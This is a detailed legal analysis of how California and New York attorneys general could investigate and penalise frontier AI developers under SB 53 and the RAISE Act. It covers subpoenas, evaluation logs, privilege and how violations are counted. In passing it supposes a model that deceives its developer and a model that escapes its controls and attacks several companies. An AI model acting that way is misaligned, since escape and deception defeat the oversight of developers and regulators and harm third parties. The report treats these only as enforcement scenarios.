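The emergency office may need technical help as much as the lawyers do. Its proposed budget was about $3 billion, with 1,914 posts, but $2.4 billion of the money was for grants and special programmes. Its most relevant experience is probably at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which it oversees. Cybersecurity specialists could assess stolen model weights, but they may be less able to judge whether a model deceived its developer.

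### What technical experts would have to explain

A lawyer can check whether a developer published a document on time, but it takes a specialist to check whether the document fairly describes the tests behind it. The main evidence would be evaluation logs, which record the tasks given to a model, its answers, the tools it could use and its scores.

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that can complete more than half of a set of dangerous tasks. It reports that its model completed 20 per cent, but according to its logs, the model had only one attempt at each task. An attacker could try many times. If each attempt at a task had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. The reported score would be accurate, but it might be misleading to conclude from it that the model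 was below the threshold.

An expert would then have to explain whether one attempt was a reasonable test. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may fail the same task every time for the same reason, so the true figure could be much lower than 89 per cent. The expert would also have to check whether the developer tested the version it released, whether safety filters were on, and whether anyone left out tasks or changed the scoring after seeing the results. The answers could determine whether a risk summary was materially misleading or the developer broke a framework commitment.

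Experts may also have to prove that the law covers the model. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the statutory threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, only the active ones count. An expert would also have to add the computation used in any later training.

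### Where the offices can find that expertise

The simplest option is to retain an outside expert for a single case. Many of the people who know frontier evaluations best have worked for a developer or depend on developers for access to models, so an office would have to check for conflicts of interest and confidentiality agreements. California judges can also exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation, under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). New York courts ask whether a novel scientific method is generally accepted in its field, which may be hard to show for a new test.

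University researchers could review logs or repeat an experiment, but repeating it may require access to a model that the developer has withdrawn or never released.

The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models in cooperation with their developers. A state could cite the center's published findings, but department rules require employees to get permission before testifying in a lawsuit to which the federal government is not a party. Permission may be hard to get while the federal government is trying to limit state AI laws.

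Other states may be more willing to help. Attorneys general often investigate large companies together, which lets them share documents and split the cost of experts. Several already take part in AI task forces, according to The Legal 500. Illinois could be especially useful because its frontier-model law requires independent audits. If lawyers for California or New York can obtain an audit, it could give them a technical account of the company's practices.

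### What California's auditing laws add

California's two auditing laws of September 2026 may eventually increase the supply of qualified experts, but neither gives the attorney general a technical team. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one. Those that do may pay market rates but may not make payment depend on the result.

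The final law gives the attorney general no role. An early version would have had the attorney general designate the private organisations and write rules for them (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A later version replaced this with a state commission on which the attorney general would have had a seat (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection), but lawmakers dropped the commission too.

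The final text also drops a presumption that would have helped certified developers defend themselves in injury and property-damage suits. It makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law relevant, but not conclusive, in a case alleging that an AI system caused harm. In the many SB 53 cases that would involve no harm, the ordinary rules of evidence would govern any audit a developer offered in its defence.

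AB 1405 mentions the attorney general only in connection with auditors. By 1 January 2029, the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors, and from that date unregistered auditors may not conduct audits covered by the law. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor and refer the matter to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A referral would concern the auditor's conduct, not the developer's compliance with SB 53.

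An audit could still produce valuable evidence against a developer. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which fits a review of SB 53 compliance. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. A report that warned of a broken commitment could help prove when the company knew about the problem. But because the report goes to the company, the attorney general would normally have to demand a copy.

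## Investigative subpoenas and their legal limits

Audit reports, test logs and internal emails stay with the developer unless someone compels it to hand them over. An attorney general can do that with an investigative subpoena before filing a lawsuit. Both states already had general statutes that grant this power, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not need to create it.

In California, the head of every state department has investigative subpoena power. The California Legislature's *2007 California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007) lets them investigate subjects "under the jurisdiction of the department". The attorney general heads the Department of Justice and is the only person who can sue for SB 53's penalties, so a suspected breach of SB 53 falls within the department's jurisdiction.

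The New York attorney general's subpoena power comes from Section 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The section, which appears in the New York State Senate's *General duties*, authorises her to "take proof" and issue subpoenas in connection with such a case. She can do so before deciding whether to sue. In 1964, an appeals court refused to cancel a subpoena issued at that stage, according to Cetient's *Security Advertising Co. v. Lefkowitz*.

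A single breach of the RAISE Act could count as "repeated" if it affects more than one person, as a false statement to the public might. If a developer objects that one breach is neither repeated nor persistent, the attorney general could also answer that she needs the records to find out whether the breach was isolated. New York's deceptive-practices statute, section 349 of the General Business Law, gives her a separate subpoena power if the suspected breach involves misleading consumers.

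The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, Senate bill S. 6953-B, would have let New York's attorney general see a developer's safety protocol on request, which would have been faster than a subpoena. The final act contains no right of access to documents. In the version published by the New York State Senate (2026), DIGIT is only required to "consider" passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to her. She can still subpoena the developer for its own copies. California's attorney general can do the same if the Office of Emergency Services withholds a report, because SB 53's limits on sharing apply to that office and not to the company that wrote the report.

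### From demand to court order

| Step | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Government Code sections 11180 to 11191 | Executive Law section 63(12) and the Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) |
| Who signs | The attorney general, or an officer authorised to run the investigation | The attorney general, usually through an assistant attorney general |
| What the state can demand | Documents, physical objects, testimony and written answers to questions | Documents and testimony |
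| How a company objects | It states its objection, refuses, and waits for the state to go to court | It asks the attorney general to withdraw or change the subpoena, then asks a court to cancel or narrow it |
| How the state compels compliance | A petition to the superior court, which orders the company to explain its refusal | A motion under CPLR 2308(b) |
| What follows if the company defies the court's order | Contempt of court | Contempt of court |

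Written questions, which California Government Code section 11181 calls interrogatories, could be especially useful in an SB 53 case. If a developer never ran a promised test, no log of it exists, but investigators can ask whether anyone ran it and who decided not to. For oral testimony, the state describes the subjects it wants to cover, and Government Code section 11184 requires the company to send the people best qualified to speak about them, so the state need not know which engineer to summon.

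A company that objects to a California subpoena cannot ask a state court to cancel it. Under *Government Code section 11187*, a court decides objections "exclusively" in a proceeding brought by the department head, here the attorney general. The company can therefore refuse without immediate punishment, but the attorney general decides when, or whether, a judge hears the dispute. If the judge finds that the attorney general issued the subpoena properly, the company must comply or face contempt.

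In New York, either the attorney general or the subpoena's recipient can go to court first. In *Schneiderman v. Rillen*, the attorney general asked the New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court, to order a man to testify, and it did. A subpoena has little force without such an order, because CPLR 2308(b) limits the initial penalty for ignoring one to $50, plus costs and any damages.

Under New York's statute, the attorney general also keeps her subpoena power after a lawsuit is filed. But a developer in litigation cannot get other agencies' documents through her, because Section 63 provides that she does not control them in a civil enforcement case. A developer that wants DIGIT's internal assessment of the developer's framework has to seek it from DIGIT.

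### What makes a subpoena enforceable

*Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) still supplies California's basic test for investigative subpoenas. The attorney general was investigating price and competition offences among concrete block makers, and one of them, Rocklite, ignored a subpoena for its records. The California Supreme Court rejected Rocklite's argument that the state could not demand evidence without a pending case. It compared the attorney general to a grand jury, which may investigate on suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

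The court held that the department may demand a company's records if it has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The state need not show that a breach probably occurred. The court also held that a corporation cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold its records.

Rocklite still won, because the state had not served the papers properly. A deputy had the subpoena handed to the company's sales manager, and a later court order left with an office manager, without the notice that the law then required. The trial judge had held the company in contempt, fined it $500 and ordered four officers jailed until it produced the records. The Supreme Court annulled the entire contempt order. California now requires the state to serve an investigative subpoena in the same way as a summons, so a mistake in service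 could still delay an investigation by months.

New York courts require slightly more than California's at the start of an investigation. They ask whether the records are reasonably related to the investigation's subject and public purpose, and they also expect some factual basis for the inquiry. That basis can fall well short of probable cause, the standard for a search warrant. A mismatch between a developer's published framework and a system card should be enough. A general wish to check that a developer is complying with the law might satisfy a California court but not a New York one.

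### A sample demand to a frontier developer

Suppose a developer promised in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons. It releases a model on 1 March, and the system card does not mention the test. The attorney general demands:

- the evaluation logs for that test, for each version that the company considered releasing between 1 December and 1 March;
- the unredacted framework that applied on the release date;
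- internal records of any event since 1 December that staff considered a possible critical safety incident.

The request for logs should pass easily. Failure to follow a framework is a breach that the attorney general can pursue, the demand identifies the test and the dates, and the logs would show whether the test took place. A request for "all documents about safety" since the company's founding would be much easier to challenge, because it could cover millions of test transcripts and every staff discussion of models unrelated to the suspected breach.

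The unredacted framework is also plainly relevant, because a redacted passage might qualify the promise. The permission to redact covers what a developer publishes, not what it hands over under a subpoena. The developer should still have the full text because of the five-year retention rule.

The request for incident records is harder to justify. A missing biological test does not suggest that the company hid an incident, so a New York judge might want a separate reason, such as a news report or an employee's tip. In California, the attorney general could argue that SB 53 also authorises an inquiry into incident reporting, and that the state may seek assurance that the developer complied. Even there, the request would be easier to defend if it were limited to the model in question.

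A developer might also lawfully delete its evaluation logs before a subpoena arrives. The retention rule does not cover test records, and the final RAISE Act omits the duty to keep them that appeared in the June 2025 text. A California appeals court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the duty to preserve electronic evidence begins when litigation is reasonably foreseeable. An early letter from the attorney general asking the company to keep its logs would make it difficult for the company to claim later that nobody foresaw a case.

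Logs from a biological-weapons test might contain dangerous instructions, but the state does not have to copy them onto its own computers. California's statute lets investigators inspect records as well as copy them, and the parties can agree on where the inspection happens, so an expert could read the most sensitive transcripts at the developer's office.

### A demand that was too broad

New York's attorney general lost a dispute over the breadth of a subpoena despite having strong facts. In October 2013 he subpoenaed the home-rental company Airbnb for information about everyone who rented out accommodation through it in New York State, including names, addresses, rental dates, prices, payment details, total revenue and any messages about tax. He suspected that many hosts were breaking a ban on short-term rentals in apartment buildings or failing to pay hotel taxes.

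In *Airbnb, Inc. v Schneiderman* (2014), Justice Connolly accepted that the attorney general's inquiry had a factual basis. An investigator had searched the website and found more than 1,000 listings in New York for entire homes, and city records suggested that few individual hosts had registered for the hotel tax. But the housing law applied only to large cities and places that had adopted it, and the taxes exempted some occasional rentals. Because the subpoena covered hosts anywhere in the state, including people who had rented out a room once, Connolly quashed all of it.

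Airbnb's other arguments failed. It said the information was confidential, but its own privacy policy allowed it to disclose data in response to subpoenas. It also claimed that compliance would be too burdensome but provided no sworn statement explaining the work involved. A frontier developer that says its logs are too large to produce would therefore need an engineer to explain how much data exists and how long extraction would take.

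The investigation continued after Airbnb's victory. A spokesman told Skift that the attorney general would reissue the subpoena to fix what he called "a narrow technical issue". A week after the ruling, Airbnb agreed to provide anonymized data, and the state could then ask for the names of particular hosts it was investigating. An overbroad demand to an AI developer would probably also lead to a delay and then a narrower demand.

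### Subpoenas that retaliate for speech

A subpoena can satisfy every ordinary requirement and still violate the First Amendment if an official issued it to punish someone for speaking. The leading recent example involves Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog that reported that advertisements on X were appearing beside extremist posts. X sued the group on 20 November 2023. The same day, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation under the state's consumer-protection law, and he then demanded a sweeping set of records.

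Paxton made his motive easy to question. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025) recounts that he called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization" in a press release and urged other attorneys general to examine it. A federal judge blocked the demand in April 2024. MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters* reports that he found the demand had led the group's journalists to censor themselves and had restricted their contact with sources. The appeals court upheld the injunction in May 2025 because Media Matters was likely to prove retaliation.

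The judges partly disagreed on what counted as harm. According to Courthouse News, Judge Harry Edwards relied on uncontested evidence of a government "campaign of retaliation", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the chilling effect alone was not enough but still voted to uphold the injunction. In a later case, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, another judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, according to the ACLU of D.C.

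AI developers often lobby over AI bills, publish essays and criticise officials, all of which is protected speech. If an attorney general announced an SB 53 inquiry the day after a developer campaigned against a new safety law, and called the company an enemy of the public in the same press release, the developer would have some basis for a retaliation claim, but it would still have to show that its speech caused the investigation. The attorney general would have a good defence if the office could point to a missing test and had treated a less outspoken company the same way.

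### Challenging a state subpoena in federal court

A developer may prefer to raise a constitutional objection to a subpoena in federal court, but until recently federal courts often held that such objections were premature. In October 2014, Mississippi's attorney general sent Google a 79-page subpoena, partly about pirated films and illegal drugs in its search results. Google persuaded a trial judge to block it, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in *Google v. Hood* (2016). The court reasoned that Google would face no penalty for ignoring the subpoena until the attorney general obtained a state court order, and that Google could raise its objections in state court.

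The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, took a similar view in *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022). Paxton had demanded documents about how Twitter moderated posts soon after it banned Donald Trump in January 2021. Twitter said the demand was retaliation. The court dismissed the case because Paxton had not tried to enforce the demand and Twitter had not shown a sufficient injury.

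That approach could leave a company without a federal hearing. The company had to wait for a state court to enforce the subpoena, and that court's ruling might then prevent a federal court from considering the same objection. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* (2026) is an opinion article praising the decision that changed this.

The case concerned First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious charity in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In November 2023 the state's attorney general subpoenaed up to ten years of information, including the names, addresses and employers of donors. Lower courts dismissed the charity's federal suit because no state court had compelled it to comply. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's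 Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that issuing the subpoena was itself the injury, because the demand would deter people from donating.

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the US Supreme Court decided only that the charity could sue. It sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful. Still, its reasoning undercuts the idea in *Hood* and *Twitter* that a demand does no harm until a judge enforces it.

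King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) predicts that businesses will have more leverage to narrow demands that affect speech or association. A developer has little basis for such an objection to a request for evaluation logs, since people are unlikely to leave an association because the state might read a model's test scores. It would have stronger grounds to object to a request for its contacts with journalists, its lobbying plans or the membership of a political coalition, so an investigator who needs only the logs has good reason not to ask for those things.

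A developer could separately challenge the disclosure duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act as compelled speech, but that would contest the law itself rather than how an attorney general investigates.

### Internal investigations by lawyers

After a serious incident, a company often asks lawyers to find out what happened and may then refuse to disclose the findings. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material that a lawyer, or someone working for one, prepares because of expected litigation, but neither protects the underlying facts.

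The closest precedent is *Attorney General v. Facebook*, which Massachusetts's highest court decided in 2021. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, Facebook hired a law firm to direct a review of other apps on its platform. Massachusetts demanded the identities of suspicious apps and the information behind Facebook's conclusions. Facebook said the whole review was protected from disclosure.

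The court held that the work-product rule applied to Facebook's review because the company had begun it in expectation of lawsuits, even though the review also served business purposes. But the rule protects lawyers' opinions much more strongly than facts, and Massachusetts had shown a substantial need for the facts, which it could not realistically reconstruct. The court sent the case back for a judge to separate the facts from the opinions. Facebook also had to list the internal communications it was withholding so that the judge could assess its claims of attorney-client privilege.

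On this reasoning, a developer could not withhold routine evaluation logs by copying a lawyer into the email, because engineers make those logs to decide whether to release a model and would make them even if no lawsuit were expected. A lawyer's notes from interviews after a model escaped its controls would be much better protected. But investigators could still ask directly which model escaped, when, and which systems it reached, because those are facts.

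Massachusetts law does not bind judges in California or New York, where companies may have stronger privilege claims. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could not order disclosure of the factual passages in a lawyer's privileged opinion letter. New York's highest court held in *Spectrum Systems v. Chemical Bank* (1991) that an outside law firm's report on suspected fraud was privileged even though it contained many facts. An attorney general who wants the facts should therefore request the original logs and question the engineers instead of fighting over the lawyers' report.

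### Trade secrets and customers' conversations

California lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The Evidence Code applies that privilege to official investigations as well as trials. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a case over a tyre accident, an appeals court required the company to show that its rubber formulas were trade secrets. The injured person then had to show why the formulas were necessary to prove the case, and failed.

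A developer could use the same argument for model weights or training methods. The argument would be weaker for the results of a promised safety test, because the attorney general could hardly prove that a risk summary was false without them. The state can also reduce the risk of disclosure. California makes it a misdemeanour for an investigating officer to reveal private business information from subpoenaed records, except for permitted purposes such as presenting evidence in court. The state may share the material with prosecutors elsewhere only if they agree to keep it equally confidential.

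Most evaluation logs contain the company's own test questions, but records of a real incident may include users' conversations. A privacy policy like Airbnb's would weaken a general claim of confidentiality, but the federal Stored Communications Act gives the contents of many electronic messages much stronger protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court also held that the government needed a warrant for the contents of stored emails. It is unsettled how far those rules protect conversations with a chatbot. An investigator can usually avoid the question by asking the developer to remove names and conversations unrelated to the incident.

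### Companies based elsewhere

California has an advantage here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. The attorney general can require any company that does business in California to produce documents, wherever they are stored, in a county where the attorney general has an office. If a company does no business in California, the state must use slower procedures for obtaining evidence from outside the state. A court can help by issuing letters rogatory, which are formal requests to a court in another jurisdiction.

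New York will more often face developers based in another state. Its antitrust law, as published by the New York State Senate, expressly allows a subpoena to be served outside New York with a court's permission. Section 63(12) has no such clause and refers only to the ordinary civil rules. Most large developers have offices in New York City, which should make service there possible. The RAISE Act's disclosure statement will also name a contact responsible for answering government inquiries, but the act does not make that person an agent for accepting subpoenas.

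A company may also argue that a state has no jurisdiction over it. ExxonMobil, then based in Texas, made this argument when Massachusetts demanded records about climate change. In *Exxon Mobil v. Attorney General* (2018), the state's highest court rejected it because the company controlled advertising for a network of petrol stations in Massachusetts. A developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers would probably lose the same argument if the inquiry concerned what it had told them.

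An attorney general who serves a demand in another jurisdiction can be sued there. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had a process server deliver his demand to Media Matters' lawyers in Washington, according to Hall Approved. The D.C. courts then accepted jurisdiction over him. Regulatory Oversight describes this as part of a growing willingness among federal courts to hear such cases.

### How long contested subpoenas take

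| Dispute | Demand | Decision | Approximate delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, New York | October 2013 | May 2014 | 7 months | Court quashed the subpoena; the parties then agreed on narrower data |
| Google, Mississippi | October 2014 | April 2016 | 18 months | Appeals court said that the federal challenge was premature |
| Facebook, Massachusetts | November 2018 | March 2021 | 28 months | Highest court ordered a further review of the documents |
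| Twitter, Texas | January 2021 | March 2022 | 14 months | Appeals court said that the federal challenge was premature |
| Media Matters, Texas | November 2023 | May 2025 | 18 months | Appeals court kept the demand blocked |
| First Choice, New Jersey | November 2023 | April 2026 | 29 months | Supreme Court allowed the federal challenge to proceed |

These six disputes produced notable rulings, so they are slower than the ordinary case, in which lawyers negotiate a narrower request and the company starts producing documents. Even so, five of the six lasted longer than the one year that California probably has to seek an SB 53 penalty. California's subpoena statute does not pause that one-year period while the parties argue. A company can also appeal an order to comply, and it has a reason to do so if the deadline is close.

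California's attorney general began investigating Facebook's privacy practices in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In November 2019 he asked a San Francisco court to enforce his demands, saying that Facebook had refused to search the emails of its two most senior executives. The petition also made a confidential investigation public. The prospect of such publicity may persuade some companies to compromise before the state files a petition.

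An investigation can be slow even when the company cooperates. New York subpoenaed ExxonMobil in November 2015 over its statements about the cost of climate change. The company produced millions of pages, and investigators discovered that it had lost some emails from its chief executive's alias account. New York did not sue until October 2018, and it lost at trial in 2019.

An attorney general who is short of time can ask the developer to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the deadline for suing while they negotiate. A developer might agree in order to avoid an immediate lawsuit. Otherwise the state can sue on the evidence it has and obtain the rest through the exchange of documents in litigation. The California Department of Justice served its subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, and the state sued on 16 November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,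 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That left less than seven weeks for any dispute over the documents, but OpenAI had already published detailed reports on the incident. A developer that had published nothing would be much harder to sue so quickly.

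## Counting violations and calculating penalties

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million "per violation", so the most a developer can owe depends on what a court counts as a violation. Suppose a system card contains a false claim about a model's safety, stays online for 100 days and attracts a million readers. If the court counts the document as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million. Counting each day would raise the maximum to $100 million, and counting each reader would raise it to $1 trillion. The state could also try to count each false sentence, or each model that the document covers.

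With no SB 53 judgment to go by, lawyers will start from older consumer-protection cases.

### How California courts have counted

California's False Advertising Law, which bans untrue or misleading advertising, has the same $2,500 cap per violation as the UCL. Neither law defines what counts as a single violation, so judges decide case by case.

In *People v. Superior Court* (1973), the attorney general sued door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, including a company called Jayhill, and wanted to count every false statement in the sales pitch as a separate violation. He alleged at least 25 against Jayhill, which would have cost the company $62,500 for each customer it approached. The California Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Mosk, thought it unreasonable to assume the legislature intended this. It counted customers instead, so a seller owed no more than $2,500 per customer, however many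 false statements that customer heard.

Counting people is harder when a false statement appears in a newspaper. In *People v. Superior Court (Forest E. Olson, Inc.)* (1979), Justice Tamura considered misleading property advertisements that had run on eight occasions. Treating every copy of the Los Angeles Times as a violation could have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute, which the court held would violate due process. The court instead counted at least one violation for each publication, plus one for every person who read the advertisement or responded to it.

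The online retailer Overstock displayed inflated comparison prices on thousands of product pages for years. The trial judge considered counting violations by viewer or by sale, but either method would have produced penalties of at least hundreds of millions of dollars, so he counted them by day instead. He set the penalty at $3,500 a day for the period up to October 2008 ($1,000 for each of three misleading pricing methods and $500 for poor controls) and $2,000 a day after that. The California Court of Appeal upheld the total of $6,828,000 in *People v Overstock* (2017).

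Five years later the same court approved a far larger count against Johnson & Johnson. Its subsidiary Ethicon sold pelvic mesh, a surgical implant for incontinence and prolapse, with instructions and marketing that concealed serious risks. The trial judge treated every deceptive set of instructions and every marketing communication as a violation and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. His total of $343,993,750 implies 275,195 violations. The California Court of Appeal (2022) removed from the count sales conversations whose content the state had not proved, which left 241,630 violations and a penalty of $302,037,500. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case, as Bloomberg Law's *J&J $302 Million Pelvic Mesh Fine a Skip for Supreme Court* (2023) reported.

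Ethicon had asked the court to count days, as in Overstock. At $1,250 a day, the penalty for the roughly ten years within the time limits would have totaled less than $5 million. The company lost that argument largely because appeal judges defer to the trial judge's choice of unit. They also noted that Ethicon had aimed its messages at doctors and prospective patients, so each message gave it a chance to make money, whereas a newspaper advertisement reaches many people who will never buy anything.

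Ashford University, an online college, lost a similar argument over its sales calls. The trial judge counted each misleading call as a violation, even if the same person received several, and the appeals court upheld this method, according to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson. The count also included calls to people outside California, because Ashford's staff had made them from inside the state. The penalty was about $22 million.

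### What SB 53 tells a court to count

A judge has less freedom in counting violations under SB 53, because the act describes the breaches. The penalty clause, as Public.Law reproduces it, refers to "a compliant document", "a statement" and "an incident". These phrases favour counting what the developer did or failed to do, rather than users, readers or days, which the clause does not mention.

Missing documents should be the easiest violations to count. Each new model needs its own transparency report, so a developer that releases three models without reports has committed three violations. A developer that owes the state a summary of internal-use assessments every quarter and sends none for a year has missed four summaries.

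Counting incidents may cause more argument. If a model escapes its controls and attacks several companies over a weekend, that could count as one incident or several, and the developer would prefer one.

A system card with 25 false sentences on the same subject is probably one violation, since the California Supreme Court refused in the encyclopedia case to multiply penalties by the number of misrepresentations. The attorney general could reply that the court did count the people who heard them. But it was applying a $2,500 cap to salespeople who spoke to customers one at a time. Treating each reader of a web page as a separate violation, at up to $1 million each, would produce penalties even more extreme than the newspaper penalty that the court in *Olson* rejected.

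A developer's failure to comply with its own framework is the hardest breach to count, because the clause doesn't specify what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer promised to test every model for biological and cyber risks, then released three models without either test. A court could find one violation because there is one framework, two because the developer broke two promises, three because it released three models, or six because it skipped six tests. Six seems defensible because each test was a separate obligation, but a judge uneasy about multiplying penalties might find only three.

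A single skipped test can also lead to several kinds of breach. By skipping the test, the developer breaks its own framework. If its transparency report doesn't mention the skipped test, the report may not comply either. If the developer then announces that it followed the framework, it makes a false statement. SB 53 does not forbid the state from seeking a penalty for each breach. The developer would object that the state was punishing one mistake three times, and the objection would have some force if all three breaches came from the same careless sentence.

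The text of the two laws gives little support for counting violations by the day. California's carpet-recycling law, *Public Resources Code section 42978*, expressly sets penalties of up to $10,000 a day, or $25,000 a day if the violation is intentional, knowing or negligent. SB 53 has no such wording. The contrast is sharper in New York because the RAISE Act itself contains a daily penalty, but only the one that DIGIT imposes over disclosure statements.

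### How severity limits the sum

Multiplying the number of violations by $1 million gives the maximum penalty. SB 53 sets no minimum and makes the amount "dependent upon the severity of the violation". A developer that files an incident report one day late has committed a violation, but a judge could reasonably impose a small fraction of the penalty for hiding the same incident for a year. A longer delay can therefore increase the penalty even when it doesn't increase the number of violations.

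SB 53 does not define severity. In false-advertising cases, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* lets the judge consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and the defendant's wealth. An attorney general could use most of these factors to argue severity, since deliberately concealing a danger is plainly worse than overlooking it. Wealth is harder to include because it describes the violator rather than the violation. In the mesh case, Johnson & Johnson's net worth of $70.4 billion helped to justify the penalty. If judges leave wealth out under SB 53, a late report would draw the same penalty whether the developer earned $600 million a year or $60 billion.

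The two California cases give a rough idea of how far below the maximum a judge might go. Overstock's misconduct was of "moderate" seriousness, and the judge imposed $1,000 a day for each pricing method, or 40 per cent of the cap. Ethicon's was "grave", and the judge in that case imposed 50 per cent. At those rates, the penalty for an SB 53 violation would be $400,000 to $500,000. But both judges were dealing with thousands of violations and had reason to keep the rate down. A judge with only four violations to penalise might go closer to the maximum.

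### A worked example

Suppose a large frontier developer does the following in one year:

- it fails to send the state one summary of its internal-use risk assessments;
- it falsely claims to have followed its framework, and publishes the claim in a system card, a blog post and a letter to customers;
- it reports one critical safety incident ten days late;
- it skips one test that its framework promised.

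| | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Missing risk summary | 1 | 1 |
| False claim, published three times | 1 | 3 |
| Late incident report | 1 | 1 |
| Framework breach | 1 | 1 |
| **Total violations** | **4** | **6** |
| Maximum in California | $4 million | $6 million |
| Maximum in New York if every violation after the first is "subsequent" | $10 million | $16 million |
| Maximum in New York if "subsequent" requires an earlier judgment | $4 million | $6 million |

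The two counts differ only on the false claim. The developer would argue that it made one statement and repeated it. The attorney general would answer that SB 53 forbids making a false statement, and that the developer made one each time it published the claim to a new audience. The mesh decision supports the attorney general, because the court counted thousands of communications that conveyed much the same message. The broad count therefore looks somewhat stronger, at least if different people wrote or approved the three texts. It would be weaker if the texts were automatic copies of one press release.

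At 40 to 50 per cent of the cap, California's penalty would range from $1.6 million on the narrow count of violations to $3 million on the broad one.

### "Subsequent" violations in New York

The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for "a first violation" and up to $3 million "per subsequent violation". In the example, the maximum for four violations is $10 million: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three. For six violations, it is $1 million plus five times $3 million, or $16 million. These totals are correct only if the higher cap applies as soon as a developer commits a second violation. If it applies only after a court has penalised the developer once, the $1 million cap applies to every violation in a first lawsuit.

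Section 1427 in the New York State Senate text does not define "subsequent" or mention an earlier judgment, finding or warning. It sets both caps in one sentence about what the attorney general may recover in "a civil action", which suggests that one lawsuit can include both first and subsequent violations. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Deal v. United States* (1993) that a "second or subsequent conviction" for a firearms offence could come from the same trial as the first. That decision does not bind New York courts interpreting their own statute, and Congress later changed the firearms law to require an earlier final conviction.

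A developer would argue that legislatures triple a penalty to punish people who ignored a warning, and that courts should resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour. It could cite Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), which described the $30 million cap in the bill's earlier version as being for "recurrent behavior". But that phrase fits either reading, since a company can repeat a breach before anyone sues it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the two caps without mentioning a need for an earlier judgment.

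The wording better supports the higher totals of $10 million and $16 million, but no judge has ruled on it yet. Even under that reading, "subsequent" should mean later in time, so a developer that published its false claim in three places at the same moment could argue that none of the three followed another. The order of the violations also affects the penalty. A developer whose worst breach came first would owe at most $1 million for it, but could owe $3 million for a trivial one a month later, subject to the severity test.

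### The much larger sums in Texas and New Mexico

Technology companies have paid, or face paying, far more under other state laws.

| Case | Statute | Maximum per violation | What the state could count | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas against Meta, 2024 settlement | Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act | $25,000 | Each unlawful capture of a person's facial data | $1.4 billion |
| Texas against Google, 2025 settlement | The same act and the Deceptive Trade Practices Act | $25,000 and $10,000 | Captures of faces and voices, and deceptive acts towards users | $1.375 billion |
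| New Mexico against Meta, 2026 jury verdict | Unfair Practices Act | $5,000 | Young users affected | $375 million |

Texas sued Meta over a Facebook feature that recognised faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. It accused Google of tracking people's locations, misleading them about private browsing, and collecting their face and voice data without consent. Because both companies settled, no court decided how many violations they had committed. The number of users still affected the settlement negotiations. Meta's $1.4 billion settlement equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 captures, and Texas has about 30 million people. A company that could owe many times more has a strong reason to settle, even for a very large sum.

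New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and jurors had to choose the number of violations. Their $375 million verdict corresponds to 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. One juror told reporters afterwards that the jury had compromised on an estimate of how many teenagers were affected and then applied the maximum penalty. Meta said it would appeal. In California, a judge would set the penalty in a comparable case, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury in UCL and false-advertising penalty cases. It is unclear whether a developer sued only under SB 53 could demand a jury.

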